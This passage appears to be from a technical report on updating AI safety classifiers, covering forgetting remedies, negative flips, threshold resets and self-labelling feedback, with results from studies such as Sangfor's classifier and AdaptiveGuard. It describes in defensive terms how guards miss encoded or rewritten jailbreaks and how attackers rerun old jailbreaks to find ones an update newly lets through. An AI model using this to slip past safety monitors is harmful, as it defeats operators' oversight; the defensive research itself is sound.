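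They also repeated the whole sequence with three other base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The final versions scored high on all six threats, and no general benchmark score fell by more than 1.7 points between v0 and v6. They report results for only the first and last versions of these models, so any losses in between are unknown.

Full retraining may take too long for larger models or much larger data sets. Dai and colleagues needed 61 hours to train their image classifier from scratch against the worst of four attacks on each picture, while most single updates took two to six hours. Their best sequence of updates had higher average accuracy than training from scratch on one data set and lower average accuracy on two others.

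### Replay

Replay is a cheaper compromise. The operator continues from the current version but mixes a store M of older examples into the new data, so that training minimizes

the average loss over D_new ∪ M.

In the two-weight example, suppose each step uses one gambling prompt and one cipher prompt. After the first step, the gambling prompt scores 0.58 and the cipher prompt 0.87, instead of 0.61 and 0.78. If the cipher prompt's score falls further, its loss and gradient grow, and the larger gradient pushes the weights back.

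Dai and colleagues trained on all known attacks in each update, sampling those with the highest error more often. This cut average forgetting from 22 points to under 3, and accuracy on warped images ended at 44.8% instead of 3.9%. The three updates took no longer than training on the newest attack alone. But the researchers could apply every old attack again to their whole training set, which gave them a much richer source of training data than a store of caught prompts.

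A larger store greatly reduces forgetting. Mi and colleagues trained an image classifier on five pairs of categories, one after another. With 200 stored images, it lost an average of 60 points of accuracy on earlier pairs, and with 5,120 it lost 15. Adversarial training, in which the classifier also learns from images altered to cause misclassification, raised the loss on ordinary images to 81 points with the small store and 38 with the large one.

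Mi and colleagues explain this through the gradients. An altered image of a new category often looks to the classifier like one of the older categories. The gradient on a wrong category's score equals the probability the classifier gives that category, so these mistakes make training lower the older categories' scores more strongly. Most of the forgetting came from confusion between old and new categories. When the researchers told the classifier which pair of categories to choose from, forgetting with the small store was only 5 points without adversarial training and 10 with it.

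This explanation doesn't directly apply to a safety classifier, which keeps the same two labels throughout. Training on disguised attacks raises the scores of everything that resembles them, so the more likely harm is an increase in false positives. Dai and colleagues' experiment is a closer parallel because its labels stayed the same and only the attacks changed. It too showed severe forgetting when the old attacks were absent.

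A small store also requires choosing which examples to keep. Mi and colleagues leave out images that are very easy to attack, because these tend to be outliers near the classifier's boundary. Sangfor instead keeps the hard cases, but its results without easy examples suggest that storing only hard cases works poorly.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use the store differently. They don't train on the old examples but only forbid steps that would harm them. If the new gradient g has a negative inner product with the gradient of any old class, they replace it with the closest vector that has none. With a single old class, that vector is

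g̃ = g − (⟨g, g_old⟩ / ⟨g_old, g_old⟩) g_old.

In the two-weight example, the gradient (0.73, −0.73) becomes (0.44, −0.88). After the step, the score for the cipher, the old class, is still 0.88, and the score for gambling, the new class, has risen to 0.58. The classifier learns the new class almost as fast as it would with the original gradient.

This method requires computing an extra gradient for every old class at every step. *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning* (2019) describes a variant that reduces the computation by using one gradient from a random sample of all the old examples. *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) notes that the original method better protects the worst-hit task, while the variant protects average performance across tasks. An operator worried about the classifier forgetting one rare but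 dangerous attack class would prefer the original.

### Penalties and distillation

Other methods work without old examples. Elastic weight consolidation makes it costly to change the weights that mattered most for earlier data. Training minimizes

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i,old)²,

where θ_i is a weight, θ_i,old its value before the update and λ the strength of the penalty. The importance F_i is the average squared gradient for that weight on the earlier data. In the two-weight example, the cipher makes the first weight four times as important as the second, so training would leave w₁ mostly alone and raise w₂. That is the direction of the weights that serve both classes.

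The operator must store two extra numbers for every weight, or 3.4 billion for a classifier of Sangfor's size. The method also protects the old classes only approximately, because it treats each weight separately and measures its importance only at its old value. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compared it with other remedies on 20 handwritten-digit recognition tasks, each with a different rotation. These are the results after five passes over each task's data.

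| Method | Final accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks mixed together | 0.89 | not applicable |
| One task after another, no remedy | 0.43 | −0.40 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.61 | −0.11 |
| A separate small network per task | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Forbidding harmful steps | 0.89 | −0.02 |

The two methods with a protective term slowed training. On these tasks, training took 11 seconds without a remedy, 169 with elastic weight consolidation and 135 with the ban on harmful steps. The unprotected network forgot less with one pass per task instead of five, with a backward transfer of only −0.08. Training longer to improve performance on the newest attack class may therefore worsen performance on older ones.

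Distillation protects what the old version did instead of protecting its weights. The operator collects a set U of texts, which need no labels, and adds a penalty whenever the new version's probabilities differ from the old version's:

L_new(θ) + λ · average over x in U of KL(p_old(x) ‖ p_new(x)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. U shouldn't contain the new attacks, because the old version misclassified those. If U is ordinary recent traffic, it may contain hardly any old attacks, in which case the penalty will do little to preserve the classifier's ability to detect them. The old version also has to classify every text in U, which adds computing time, and the new version learns its mistakes too. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also object that fixing the old predictions rules out any improvement on old tasks. *Exploring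 the Forgetting in Adversarial Training* found that image classifiers forget even within one run of adversarial training, and proposed a form of distillation with several teachers as a remedy.

Dai and colleagues tried a penalty on the distance between the classifier's outputs for an original picture and its altered copy. If alterations change the outputs less, the classifier has less to forget. With the penalty, learning about warping lowered the classifier's accuracy on the first kind of noise by under 8 points, instead of 24. However, the first training run took twice as long, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 91.2% to 89.4%. An operator could use the same penalty for a text classifier by keeping each plain request paired with its disguised version. Sangfor's rewriting rules produce such pairs, but Ming and colleagues don't report training on them with this kind of penalty.

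### Small add-on weights and the AdaptiveGuard results

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix W becomes

W + (α/r) BA,

where B has only r columns, A has only r rows and α is a scaling factor. With r = 32, a matrix of 768 by 768 needs about 49,000 trainable numbers instead of 590,000. The operator can restore the original classifier exactly by removing the addition. But while the addition is in place it changes the scores of all traffic, old attacks included. If successive updates train the same addition, each can overwrite what the previous one put there.

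Yang and colleagues use LoRA to update AdaptiveGuard, their system that searches for unusual prompts. They first showed why a static classifier needs updates by testing Llama Guard, which caught 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts. When they rewrote the same prompts, it caught 50% of those in a template that assembles the question from pieces, 20% of those hidden in program code and 12% of those in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Llama Guard's weights never changed, so the drop came from unfamiliar prompts rather than forgetting.

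Yang and colleagues then updated the classifiers on ten kinds of attack and retested them on 954 prompts resembling their system's original training data. AdaptiveGuard ended with a median F1 of 85%, and the larger Llama Guard with 80%. These figures compare final levels, so they don't show which classifier lost more. AdaptiveGuard's F1 stayed within 0.4 points throughout the updates, which is better evidence that it kept its original knowledge. When Yang and colleagues trained all of AdaptiveGuard's weights instead of a LoRA addition, its F1 was 80%.

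A classifier that flagged every prompt in this test set would also have an F1 of 80%, if F1 counts harmful prompts as the positive class. Its recall would be 100% and its precision 67%, because 640 of the 954 prompts were harmful. The version with all weights retrained caught 100% of the new attacks, as such a classifier would. The updates contained only attacks, so a drift toward flagging everything is plausible, and F1 alone isn't enough to rule it out.

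For most of these tests, Yang and colleagues reset the classifier to the same starting point before each kind of attack, so the tests can't show whether learning the tenth attack damages detection of the first. In a separate run, they updated one classifier on all ten attacks in sequence. It caught 100% of the held-out prompts for every attack, and they conclude that it remembered the earlier ones. But they describe testing the classifier after each update on the attack it had just learned, and they report no retest of the earlier attacks at the end.

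Without that retest, nobody can calculate forgetting, because the classifier could have earned the same ten perfect scores even if it could no longer detect the first attack by the time it learned the last. Each test set also held only 50 prompts, all harmful. A classifier that misses 2% of harmful prompts would catch all 50 more than a third of the time, and one that blocked everything would also score 100%. A convincing test would run the final version on all ten attacks and on harmless prompts.

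Sangfor's comparison adds some evidence that light updates do little damage to general performance. Ming and colleagues applied AdaptiveGuard's method to the deployed classifier, apparently v0. On each of six general benchmarks, the updated classifier scored no more than one point below v0. They report only one score per threat, so we again can't tell whether learning one threat made the classifier forget another.

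### Separate detectors and external memory

An operator can avoid interference by training a separate detector for each attack class and blocking a request if any of them flags it. Adding a detector leaves the old ones unchanged, but the false positives add up. If 20 detectors each wrongly flag 0.05% of harmless requests, and they rarely flag the same ones, together they flag about 1%. To keep the combined false positive rate fixed, the operator has to raise every detector's threshold each time they add one, which lowers recall on the old attacks. Running 20 detectors also takes more compute than running one.

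Separate detectors can't learn from each other either. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiment, the separate networks forgot nothing but reached only 0.67 accuracy, compared with 0.89 for one network trained on all tasks together. Each separate network was a twentieth of the usual size and saw few examples. Each image also came with a label identifying its task, an advantage that a safety service lacks.

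Another option is to keep the classifier's weights fixed and store information about new attacks as text. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang et al., 2026) builds a memory in which each entry describes when to block a certain kind of attack and when to allow a harmless request that resembles it. For every new prompt, the system looks up similar entries, discards those that don't apply and gives the rest to a language model, which decides whether to block the prompt. When the memory was allowed to grow during a stream of unfamiliar attacks, F1 improved in 11 of 12 cases.

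A guard with such a memory can still get worse at detecting old attacks, because the system may rewrite or delete entries and the search may return new entries in place of old ones. A growing memory can also lead to over-blocking. Other guards with a memory wrongly refused 28% to 53% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. Choi and colleagues' paired entries reduced this to between 7% and 14%, but required extra language-model calls for every prompt.

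### How little is known about safety classifiers

Researchers rarely retest a safety classifier on every earlier threat after every update, as Sangfor did. Sangfor's results cover one remedy, six threats and a few months. Ming and colleagues didn't train a second version on each new threat in turn, without the old data, so their results don't show how much forgetting the full retraining prevented. It could be 50 points, as with the warped images, or very little.

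Reports on other continually trained classifiers often give only a final average. *DARWIN* (2026), for example, trains a classifier against an attacker that keeps developing new jailbreaks, and reports that the classifier catches an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks. Such an average can stay high while detection of one attack class gets worse. Malware researchers have compared several of the remedies by the negative flips they cause, but their detectors analyze program features rather than conversations.

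Much of the research on forgetting and safety concerns chatbots' own refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety behavior after customers fine-tune a model as a case of forgetting and applies the standard remedies. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) warns that adding safety examples to later training doesn't reliably preserve that behavior. It argues that models learn refusals as an exception to the way they normally write, which later training easily overwrites. It gets better results with refusals that respond to the specific request. A classifier that outputs a label may not have this problem, but the finding is still a reason to check whether replay has worked.

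### How long to keep old attacks

Full retraining, replay and any measurement of forgetting all require the operator to keep old attacks. Disk space is hardly an obstacle. At 2 kilobytes per record, Sangfor's 200,000 original records would take up 400 megabytes. Training time is a more serious limit, but replaying only a sample of the old records shortens it.

The harder limits are legal and contractual. Caught attacks come from real conversations, which may contain names, health details or company secrets. Data protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restrict how long companies may keep personal data and often give people a right to have it erased. Business customers may demand shorter retention periods. A collection of working jailbreaks is also a security risk if it leaks.

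Operators can meet most of these concerns by keeping substitutes for the original conversations. Sangfor's classifier learns from generated examples, and more can be produced from its staff's written descriptions and rewriting rules. An operator who kept such descriptions and rules could delete the customer's conversation and still replay the attack class years later. However, generated examples may miss details of the real attack, and a test set made by the same rules would miss them too. It is therefore worth keeping a small set of real attacks for testing, with the personal details removed. If a version catches all of 300 such prompts, the operator can be fairly confident that it misses no more than about 1% of attacks like them.

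Elastic weight consolidation and distillation don't need stored attacks for training, which makes them attractive where deletion rules are strict. But an operator who has deleted every old attack can't check whether these methods prevented forgetting. Both methods also carry over what the old version learned from the deleted records, as does any update that starts from the old weights. Retraining from the base model avoids this if the operator first removes the records and everything generated from them.

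## Cases that get worse while the average improves

Forgetting is a drop in average performance, but individual verdicts can get worse even when the average improves. A new version that corrects forty of the old version's mistakes but lets through thirty attacks the old version caught will still score higher overall.

### Counting changes in both directions

To find such cases, the operator runs the old and new versions on the same N labeled items and compares the verdicts one by one. A negative flip is an item that the old version judged correctly and the new version judges wrongly. A positive flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate (NFR) and positive flip rate (PFR) are shares of the whole set:

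NFR = (items that only the old version got right) / N

PFR = (items that only the new version got right) / N.

Let B be the share of items that both versions got right. The old version's accuracy is B + NFR, and the new version's is B + PFR. Subtracting one from the other removes B:

fall in accuracy = (B + NFR) − (B + PFR) = NFR − PFR.

The change in accuracy after an update is the share of cases the update fixes minus the share it breaks, so both shares can be large while accuracy barely moves. Suppose an operator tests two versions on 1,000 old attacks, and the old version catches 950 and the new one 960. The new version may still miss attacks that the old one caught.

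| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Old version misses | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The NFR is 3%, the PFR is 4%, and the share of attacks caught rises by one percentage point. The 30 new misses can't be worked out from the totals alone, because going from 950 to 960 catches is consistent with anywhere from 0 to 40 negative flips. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a rise in accuracy from 90% to 91% can mean that anywhere from 1% to 19% of verdicts changed.

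Researchers use different denominators. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of items the old version got right, which here gives 30/950, or 3.2%. Counting harmful and harmless items separately also helps, because a negative flip is a new miss if the item is harmful and a new wrong block if it is harmless.

The term comes from *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which studied updates of image classifiers. Earlier work on backward-compatible updates aimed to make new models work alongside old ones, but measured compatibility by average error.

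Flips can occur without new data. Yan and colleagues trained the same network twice on the same photographs, and the two runs had almost identical error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%. But for 6.44% of the test pictures, only the first run was right, because chance differences in training changed which pictures the network got wrong. An operator who retrains from the base model every round, as Sangfor does, may therefore see some flips even when the training set hardly changes. Sangfor should see fewer than in this experiment, because each of its versions starts from the same pretrained weights.

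### What an attacker gains by trying again

An attacker who has tried all 1,000 attacks on the old version knows 50 that work. After the update, only 10 of those 50 still work. If the attacker threw away the 950 failures, the update has removed 80% of their working attacks. But if they kept the failures, they can rerun the whole collection with a script and find the 30 that now get through, which leaves them with 40 working attacks, only 20% fewer than before.

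Retrying takes little effort, and one success may be enough, since a jailbreak that works for one question often works for others. The attacker can also try again after every release, so each attack has to get past only one of many versions. Meanwhile, the operator may have told customers that the attack no longer works.

Antivirus makers know this problem. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni et al., 2025) points out that a few malware families dominate Android for years, and that their makers reuse old samples or change them slightly. Antivirus products therefore often combine a learned detector with signatures, which recognize known files exactly and give the same verdict after every update. The operator of a safety classifier could likewise keep a list of caught attacks and block them regardless of the classifier's verdict. This would stop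 exact copies but not slightly rewritten ones.

### Flips in Android malware detectors

Ghiani and colleagues measured how often updates cause such new misses, using two collections of apps with known dates. ELSA contains 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malicious, and TESSERACT contains about 237,000 from 2014 to 2018. The main detector was a small neural network that took several thousand yes-or-no features of each app as input. They divided each collection into three-month periods and updated the detector once per period, training on 80% of the apps and holding back the rest for testing. After each update, they compared the new version with the previous one on test apps from every period so far.

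The study compared plain fine-tuning on the newest quarter with retraining on all data and with several common remedies for forgetting, including replay and weight penalties. On ELSA, the negative flip rate on malware was 3.17% with plain fine-tuning and 1.16% with retraining on all data. It was 3.40% with synaptic intelligence and 3.38% with elastic weight consolidation, which are similar weight penalties, and 3.46% with a method that forbids harmful training steps. These three remedies showed no sign of helping, but the results varied by about 1.5 points, so they weren't clearly worse than plain fine-tuning either.

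Distillation reduced the flip rate to 1.48%. This fits the definition of a flip, because distillation acts directly on the detector's outputs. Under a weight penalty, even a small change in the parameters can move an item near the boundary to the other side.

Flip rates also depended on the type of detector. With a linear classifier, most methods that didn't retrain on all the data had flip rates of 5% to 6%, and the highest was 6.44%. Overall, Ghiani and colleagues conclude that updates cause up to 3–6% of malware to slip past a detector that had previously caught it.

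Harmless apps flipped less often than malicious ones, at 0.48% with plain fine-tuning on ELSA, but there were nine times as many of them. Among 10,000 apps in these proportions, an update would cause about 32 new misses and 43 new false alarms. The ratio of harmless to harmful traffic is far higher in most AI services, so even a very low flip rate on harmless traffic could affect many users.

### Positive-congruent training and its cost

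Ordinary distillation also copies the old version's mistakes. Yan and colleagues' remedy, positive-congruent training, puts more weight on the items the old version got right. Ghiani and colleagues used this form of it:

minimize Σ L(y_i, f(x_i)) + λ Σ [α + β · c_i] · ½‖f(x_i) − f_old(x_i)‖².

The first sum is the usual training loss, which compares the new version's output f(x_i) with the correct label y_i. The second penalizes the squared distance between the new and old versions' outputs before they are converted to probabilities. The indicator c_i is 1 if the old version classified item i correctly and 0 otherwise. λ sets the strength of the whole penalty, α applies to every item, and β adds weight to the items the old version classified correctly.

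With α = 0, the new version would be free to correct every old mistake. Ghiani and colleagues chose α = 1 and β = 0.5, which gives the penalty a weight of 1.5 on items the old version got right and 1 on items it got wrong. The penalty therefore pulls the new version toward the old version's mistakes two-thirds as strongly as toward its correct answers. In their tests, raising α reduced flips but also lowered F1.

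On ELSA, adding this penalty to synaptic intelligence cut negative flips on malware from 3.40% to 1.19%, while recall fell by less than a percentage point. Elsewhere, recall fell by more. In the table, "later apps" means test apps from the newest quarter onward.

| Data and method | NFR on malware, without → with | Recall, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| ELSA, synaptic intelligence | 3.40% → 1.19% | 83.87% → 83.09% |
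| TESSERACT, synaptic intelligence | 2.92% → 1.75% | 85.01% → 81.18% |
| TESSERACT, synaptic intelligence, later apps | 2.14% → 0.79% | 70.64% → 61.98% |
| ELSA, larger network reading app instructions, plain fine-tuning | 7.08% → 3.35% | 76.33% → 63.90% |

In the last row, the penalty prevented about 37 new misses per 1,000 malicious apps at each update, but the resulting detector missed 124 more of them in total. A low negative flip rate is therefore a poor goal by itself. The rate is zero if the operator never updates the classifier, and a detector that catches less malware has fewer correct detections that an update could turn into misses.

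Part of the lost recall may come from a shift toward labeling apps harmless. On ELSA with synaptic intelligence, precision rose from 85.9% to 90.2%, and F1 rose too. Ghiani and colleagues didn't hold the false positive rate fixed, so a lower threshold might have recovered some of the missed malware. When the detector had to name the malware's family and learned ten new families at a time, adding the penalty to synaptic intelligence with replay raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 78.1%.

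Retraining on all the data produced about as few flips on ELSA as synaptic intelligence with the penalty, and its recall was four points higher. An operator who can do full retraining therefore has less reason to use positive-congruent training. Ghiani and colleagues recommend the penalty mainly where the return of an old threat would do serious harm, and consider it less useful where malware quickly becomes obsolete. Old jailbreaks remain available online, which favors the penalty, but a safety classifier must also learn new attacks quickly, so a loss like the one on later apps would be a drawback.

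### Evidence from language-model classifiers

The definitions and the attacker's advantage apply to any classifier, but the malware percentages may not hold for safety classifiers. A safety classifier usually starts from a pretrained language model and reads text instead of a fixed list of features. Its labels are also less clear, because it has to judge borderline prompts, whereas Ghiani and colleagues discarded apps on which too few virus scanners agreed. Positive-congruent training may give extra weight to wrong labels. After a policy change, the operator has to relabel the test set before counting negative flips, or the count will include intended changes.

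Published averages can give a minimum for the flip rate. NFR − PFR equals the fall in accuracy and PFR can't be negative, so NFR must be at least as large as the fall. Of the 500 classical Chinese attacks that Ming and colleagues reproduced from published research, Sangfor's classifier caught 474 before the gambling update and 449 afterwards, so at least 25 (5%) flipped from caught to missed. At least another 14 flipped in the role-play update. On Sangfor's own classical Chinese test set, F1 fell by only 0.3 points in the gambling update, so that test barely showed the loss.

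A similar calculation can be done for public classifiers. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tests several on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 3 classified 94.80% of them correctly and its successor, Llama Guard 4, 93.21%, so at least 1.59% of the prompts went from correct to incorrect. But Llama Guard 4 is a larger model, so this was a change of product as well as a retraining.

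*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports the largest effect, which came from fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on additional harmful and harmless prompts. Fine-tuning raised the model's average recall on 24 outside benchmarks from 30% to 44%, but it also raised the share of harmless prompts the model flagged on XSTest, a set of prompts that sound dangerous, from 1.6% to 29.6%. At least 28% of these harmless prompts were therefore classified correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly after it, even though the false positive rate on the researchers' own directly worded harmless prompts fell from 1.9% to 0.7%.

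The same experiment includes the closest test of something like positive-congruent training on a safety classifier. With a distillation penalty on the classifier's verdict and more harmless training prompts, the rate on XSTest was 13.3% and recall was 47.5%. The researchers made both changes at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone. The same combination apparently lowered recall on another classifier, Qwen3Guard.

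Other studies count flips in language models that aren't safety classifiers. Sheng and Lu looked at five updates within model families that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On a test of 500 programming problems, each new model still failed 17 to 40 problems that the old one had solved. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when the average gain was small. Small gains may be usual for a classifier that already performs well and learns one new attack class at a time.

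Sheng and Lu also tried using the old model for the 10% of requests that seemed most likely to flip. Only one of the cases they highlight showed a clear net gain (1.8 points), because the old model also undid some of the new one's improvements. A safety service could instead run both versions and block whatever either one flags. In the example with 1,000 attacks, this would catch 990, but the two versions' false positives would add up, as they do with separate detectors.

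Some verdicts change without an update. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to a chatbot 20 times each, with different random seeds and settings, and the decision to refuse or help changed at least once for 32% of them. A classifier that compares a computed score with a threshold should be much more stable than a chatbot. But an operator whose classifier samples its answers at random should first compare two runs of the old version, so that a statistical test can separate flips caused by the update from random ones. Verdicts can also change when a system adds retrieved documents to a request, and *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) measures how often this happens.

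There seems to be no study that follows the same attacks through successive versions of a safety classifier, with and without positive-congruent training, at a fixed false positive rate. Such a study should also test rewritten attacks. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which a classifier still judges an item correctly but is no longer robust to altered versions of it. After such an update, a safety classifier could still block the stored wording of a jailbreak but start to miss small rewrites, and this regression would not show up as a flip.

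### Flips caused by resetting the threshold

A classifier can also miss an attack it used to catch, even if the attack's score hasn't changed, when the operator raises the threshold after training to keep the false positive rate constant.

Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1, and the scores of old attacks have mean 5 and spread 1. A false positive rate of 0.1% puts the threshold 3.09 spreads above the harmless mean. The share of attacks missed is

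Φ(threshold − 5),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. An update then increases the harmless spread to 1.2 and leaves the attacks' scores exactly as they were.

| | Harmless spread | Threshold | False positive rate | Old attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0 | 3.09 | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| After, old threshold | 1.2 | 3.09 | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| After, reset threshold | 1.2 | 3.71 | 0.1% | 9.8% |

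If the operator keeps the old threshold, wrong blocks increase fivefold. If they reset it, the 7% of old attacks that score between 3.09 and 3.71 become negative flips. Replaying old attacks in training wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since the classifier still gives them the same scores. The operator would have to bring the harmless scores back down, for instance by adding harmless training examples like the ones that now score high. Positive-congruent training might also help, because its penalty covers harmless items too.

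A small group of harmless prompts can have an even larger effect. Suppose the spread of harmless scores stays at 1, but the update raises the scores of 0.2% of harmless traffic, perhaps questions about securing code, to around 4.5. To keep the false positive rate at 0.1%, the operator has to raise the threshold to about 4.5, which lets about half of this group through. The classifier then misses 31% of old attacks, including attacks unrelated to code. A separate threshold for each subject would limit the damage, but the operator would need enough harmless examples in every subject to set it.

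Resetting the threshold isn't always harmful. If an update raises all scores by 1, a threshold of 4.09 restores both original error rates, while keeping the old threshold would raise the false positive rate to 1.8%. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied how changing a language model affects small classifiers that read its internal activations. The new mean and spread of the harmless scores were enough to reproduce the change in false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 cases, and in 77% of the 22 cases where the rate had moved substantially.

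Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, proposes converting each new version's scores to a fixed scale on which 0.5 always means a false positive rate of 0.1%, so that customers can keep their settings when the classifier changes. The conversion uses only harmless examples, so it would work equally well for a version that had stopped detecting an old attack class. Berlin therefore leaves detection to a separate comparison of how much each version catches at the same false positive rate. For old attacks, that comparison has to match results item by item at each version's final threshold.

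Setting the threshold also introduces noise. To estimate a false positive rate p to within a relative error r, Berlin gives the approximate number of harmless examples as

n ≈ 4 / (r² p).

Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within 25% either way, or about 0.075% to 0.125%, takes 64,000 examples. In the example with normal distributions, that range puts the share of missed attacks before the update between 2.4% and 3.4%. Two thresholds set on different samples could therefore disagree on about one old attack in a hundred, even without retraining.

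## Classifiers that learn from their own verdicts

The remedies for forgetting and negative flips assume that the training labels are right. But a large service receives far more traffic than people can label, so operators rely partly on the current classifier. Its verdicts may become the labels for the next version, or determine which requests get an answer that the operator can check later or what reviewers see. In each case, its mistakes affect what the next version learns, even if no attacker exploits the feedback.

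### Three ways mistakes feed back

In self-labelling, the current version labels new traffic, and the operator trains the next version on those labels as if they were correct. This can help when attacks change gradually. If the current version catches an attack slightly different from earlier ones, the attack enters the training set as harmful, and the next version can recognize variants a little further away. But if the current version misses an attack, the attack enters as harmless, and training lowers the harm score of similar inputs. The next version is more likely to miss such attacks and add more wrong labels.

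Self-labelling also makes these mistakes hard to notice. If the operator tests the new version on the old version's labels, repeating an old mistake counts as correct and fixing it counts as an error.

Evidence about a classifier's mistakes is selective because the language model answers only the requests that the classifier lets through. A harmful answer shows that the classifier should have blocked the request. When the classifier blocks a harmless request, there is no answer to examine, so the mistake looks like a correct block unless the user complains. Operators therefore find misses more easily than wrong blocks, and updates based on this evidence tend to make the classifier stricter.

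*GuardrailAgent* (2026), a jailbreak defense built from language-model agents, uses feedback of this kind. When its request checker misses a jailbreak and its answer checker catches it, the system saves the prompt to add to its collection of known jailbreaks in a future update. This feedback can't correct a wrongly blocked request, because there is no answer for the answer checker to check. To find such errors, an operator could have people review a random sample of blocked requests, or generate the missing answers without sending them to anyone. With Fable 5, a weaker model answers blocked requests, but a harmless answer from that model doesn't show what Fable 5 would have written.

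The third problem is sampling bias, which arises when reviewers see only the traffic that the current version flags. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, the classifier flagged 179, of which 80 were harmful, and let 20 harmful ones through. Reviewers who check every flag will correct the 99 wrong ones but see none of the 20 misses, so in their labels the classifier catches every harmful request. Training on these corrections tends to make the classifier more lenient. Selective evidence has the opposite effect, but the two biases don't cancel out because they affect different requests.

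The two-stage system in Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* would create this problem if the operator took training labels only from the second stage. The second classifier can correct the first one's false alarms, but it never receives the exchanges that the first one wrongly let through. Yang and colleagues' AdaptiveGuard has a similar weakness because it learns from prompts that its own novelty detector picks out. The detector completely missed two of the six Sangfor threats and picked out only 20–60% of the examples for the other four.

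Sangfor's search for unusual conversations has a milder form of the problem. Ming and colleagues recalculate its cut-off after each update so that a category the classifier has learned no longer looks new. The search is then less likely to find further misses in that category. Sangfor also collects attacks independently of this search, from customers, internal testing, research papers and security forums.

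To find misses directly, the operator has to review some unflagged traffic. In the example, a random sample of 500 from the 9,821 unflagged requests would contain about one of the 20 misses. If reviewers find one, the operator can estimate the total by multiplying the number found by 9,821/500, but an estimate based on one miss is very rough. Harmful requests are rarer in most real services, so a random sample would contain even fewer misses.

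*Persona Guardrail* makes better use of reviewers' time with a stronger model, which classifies production traffic without seeing the guardrail's verdict and so can't copy it. An independent review then settles the disagreements and checks a sample of the agreements, which can reveal mistakes both models make.

### When a labelling error grows

Whether a labelling error grows depends on how many new mistakes it causes and how many the operator corrects. Let m_t be the share of attacks that version t mislabels as harmless. Let c be the share of those errors that the operator corrects before training, and g the number of misses that each remaining error causes in the next version. Then

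m_(t+1) = g(1 − c)m_t.

Suppose the first version mislabels 2% of attacks and g is 1.5. These numbers are invented.

| How the operator checks labels | Share of misses corrected | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 2% | 3% | 4.5% |
| People review only flagged items | 0% | 2% | 3% | 4.5% |
| People relabel a random half of all items | 50% | 2% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| A second signal catches most misses | 80% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

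With 1,000 attacks per round, the classifier misses 45 in round three without a check and about two with the second signal. The error shrinks whenever g(1 − c) is below 1, so shrinking it in this example requires correcting more than a third of the misses. Reviewing flagged items more carefully doesn't correct any misses, because missed attacks were never flagged.

The value of g depends on the rest of the training set. If the set contains many correctly labeled attacks like the missed one, they can outweigh the wrong label. Then g may be below 1, in which case the error dies out without any check. If the missed attack resembles nothing else in the set, the wrong label is the only evidence about it, and g is likely to be higher.

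Drift also keeps adding new misses. If it adds a share d each round and g(1 − c) is below 1, the error rate settles at

d / [1 − g(1 − c)].

With d at 0.5%, correcting half the errors holds the rate at 2%, and correcting 80% brings it down to about 0.7%.

### Self-labelling on ten months of jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues tested self-labelling on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. The researchers reconstructed the votes from archived copies of the site and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. About half the draws favored jailbreaks with the most votes, to imitate novices, and the rest favored those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users.

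The other 900 or so came from an existing collection of forum posts and shared prompts, which the researchers relabeled by hand because its labels were unreliable. They gave almost every jailbreak its own harmful question, which kept the detector from relying on familiar questions. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, in which the researchers found and relabeled 54 hidden jailbreaks.

The experiment started with a 3-billion-parameter detector trained on the first month of data, using human labels. Each week's version then labeled the next week's prompts, and a new version was trained on all the data so far. The two baselines were the frozen detector described earlier, whose miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, and a detector retrained weekly on correct labels.

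At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the self-labelled detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, as many as the one trained on human labels, while the frozen detector caught 95.8%. In the last month of data, the self-labelled detector caught 99.7% even with monthly instead of weekly retraining.

The self-labeled detector's performance depended heavily on its starting data. With only one week of human-labeled data, it could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

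| Training | Started from one month | Started from one week |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 97.3% |

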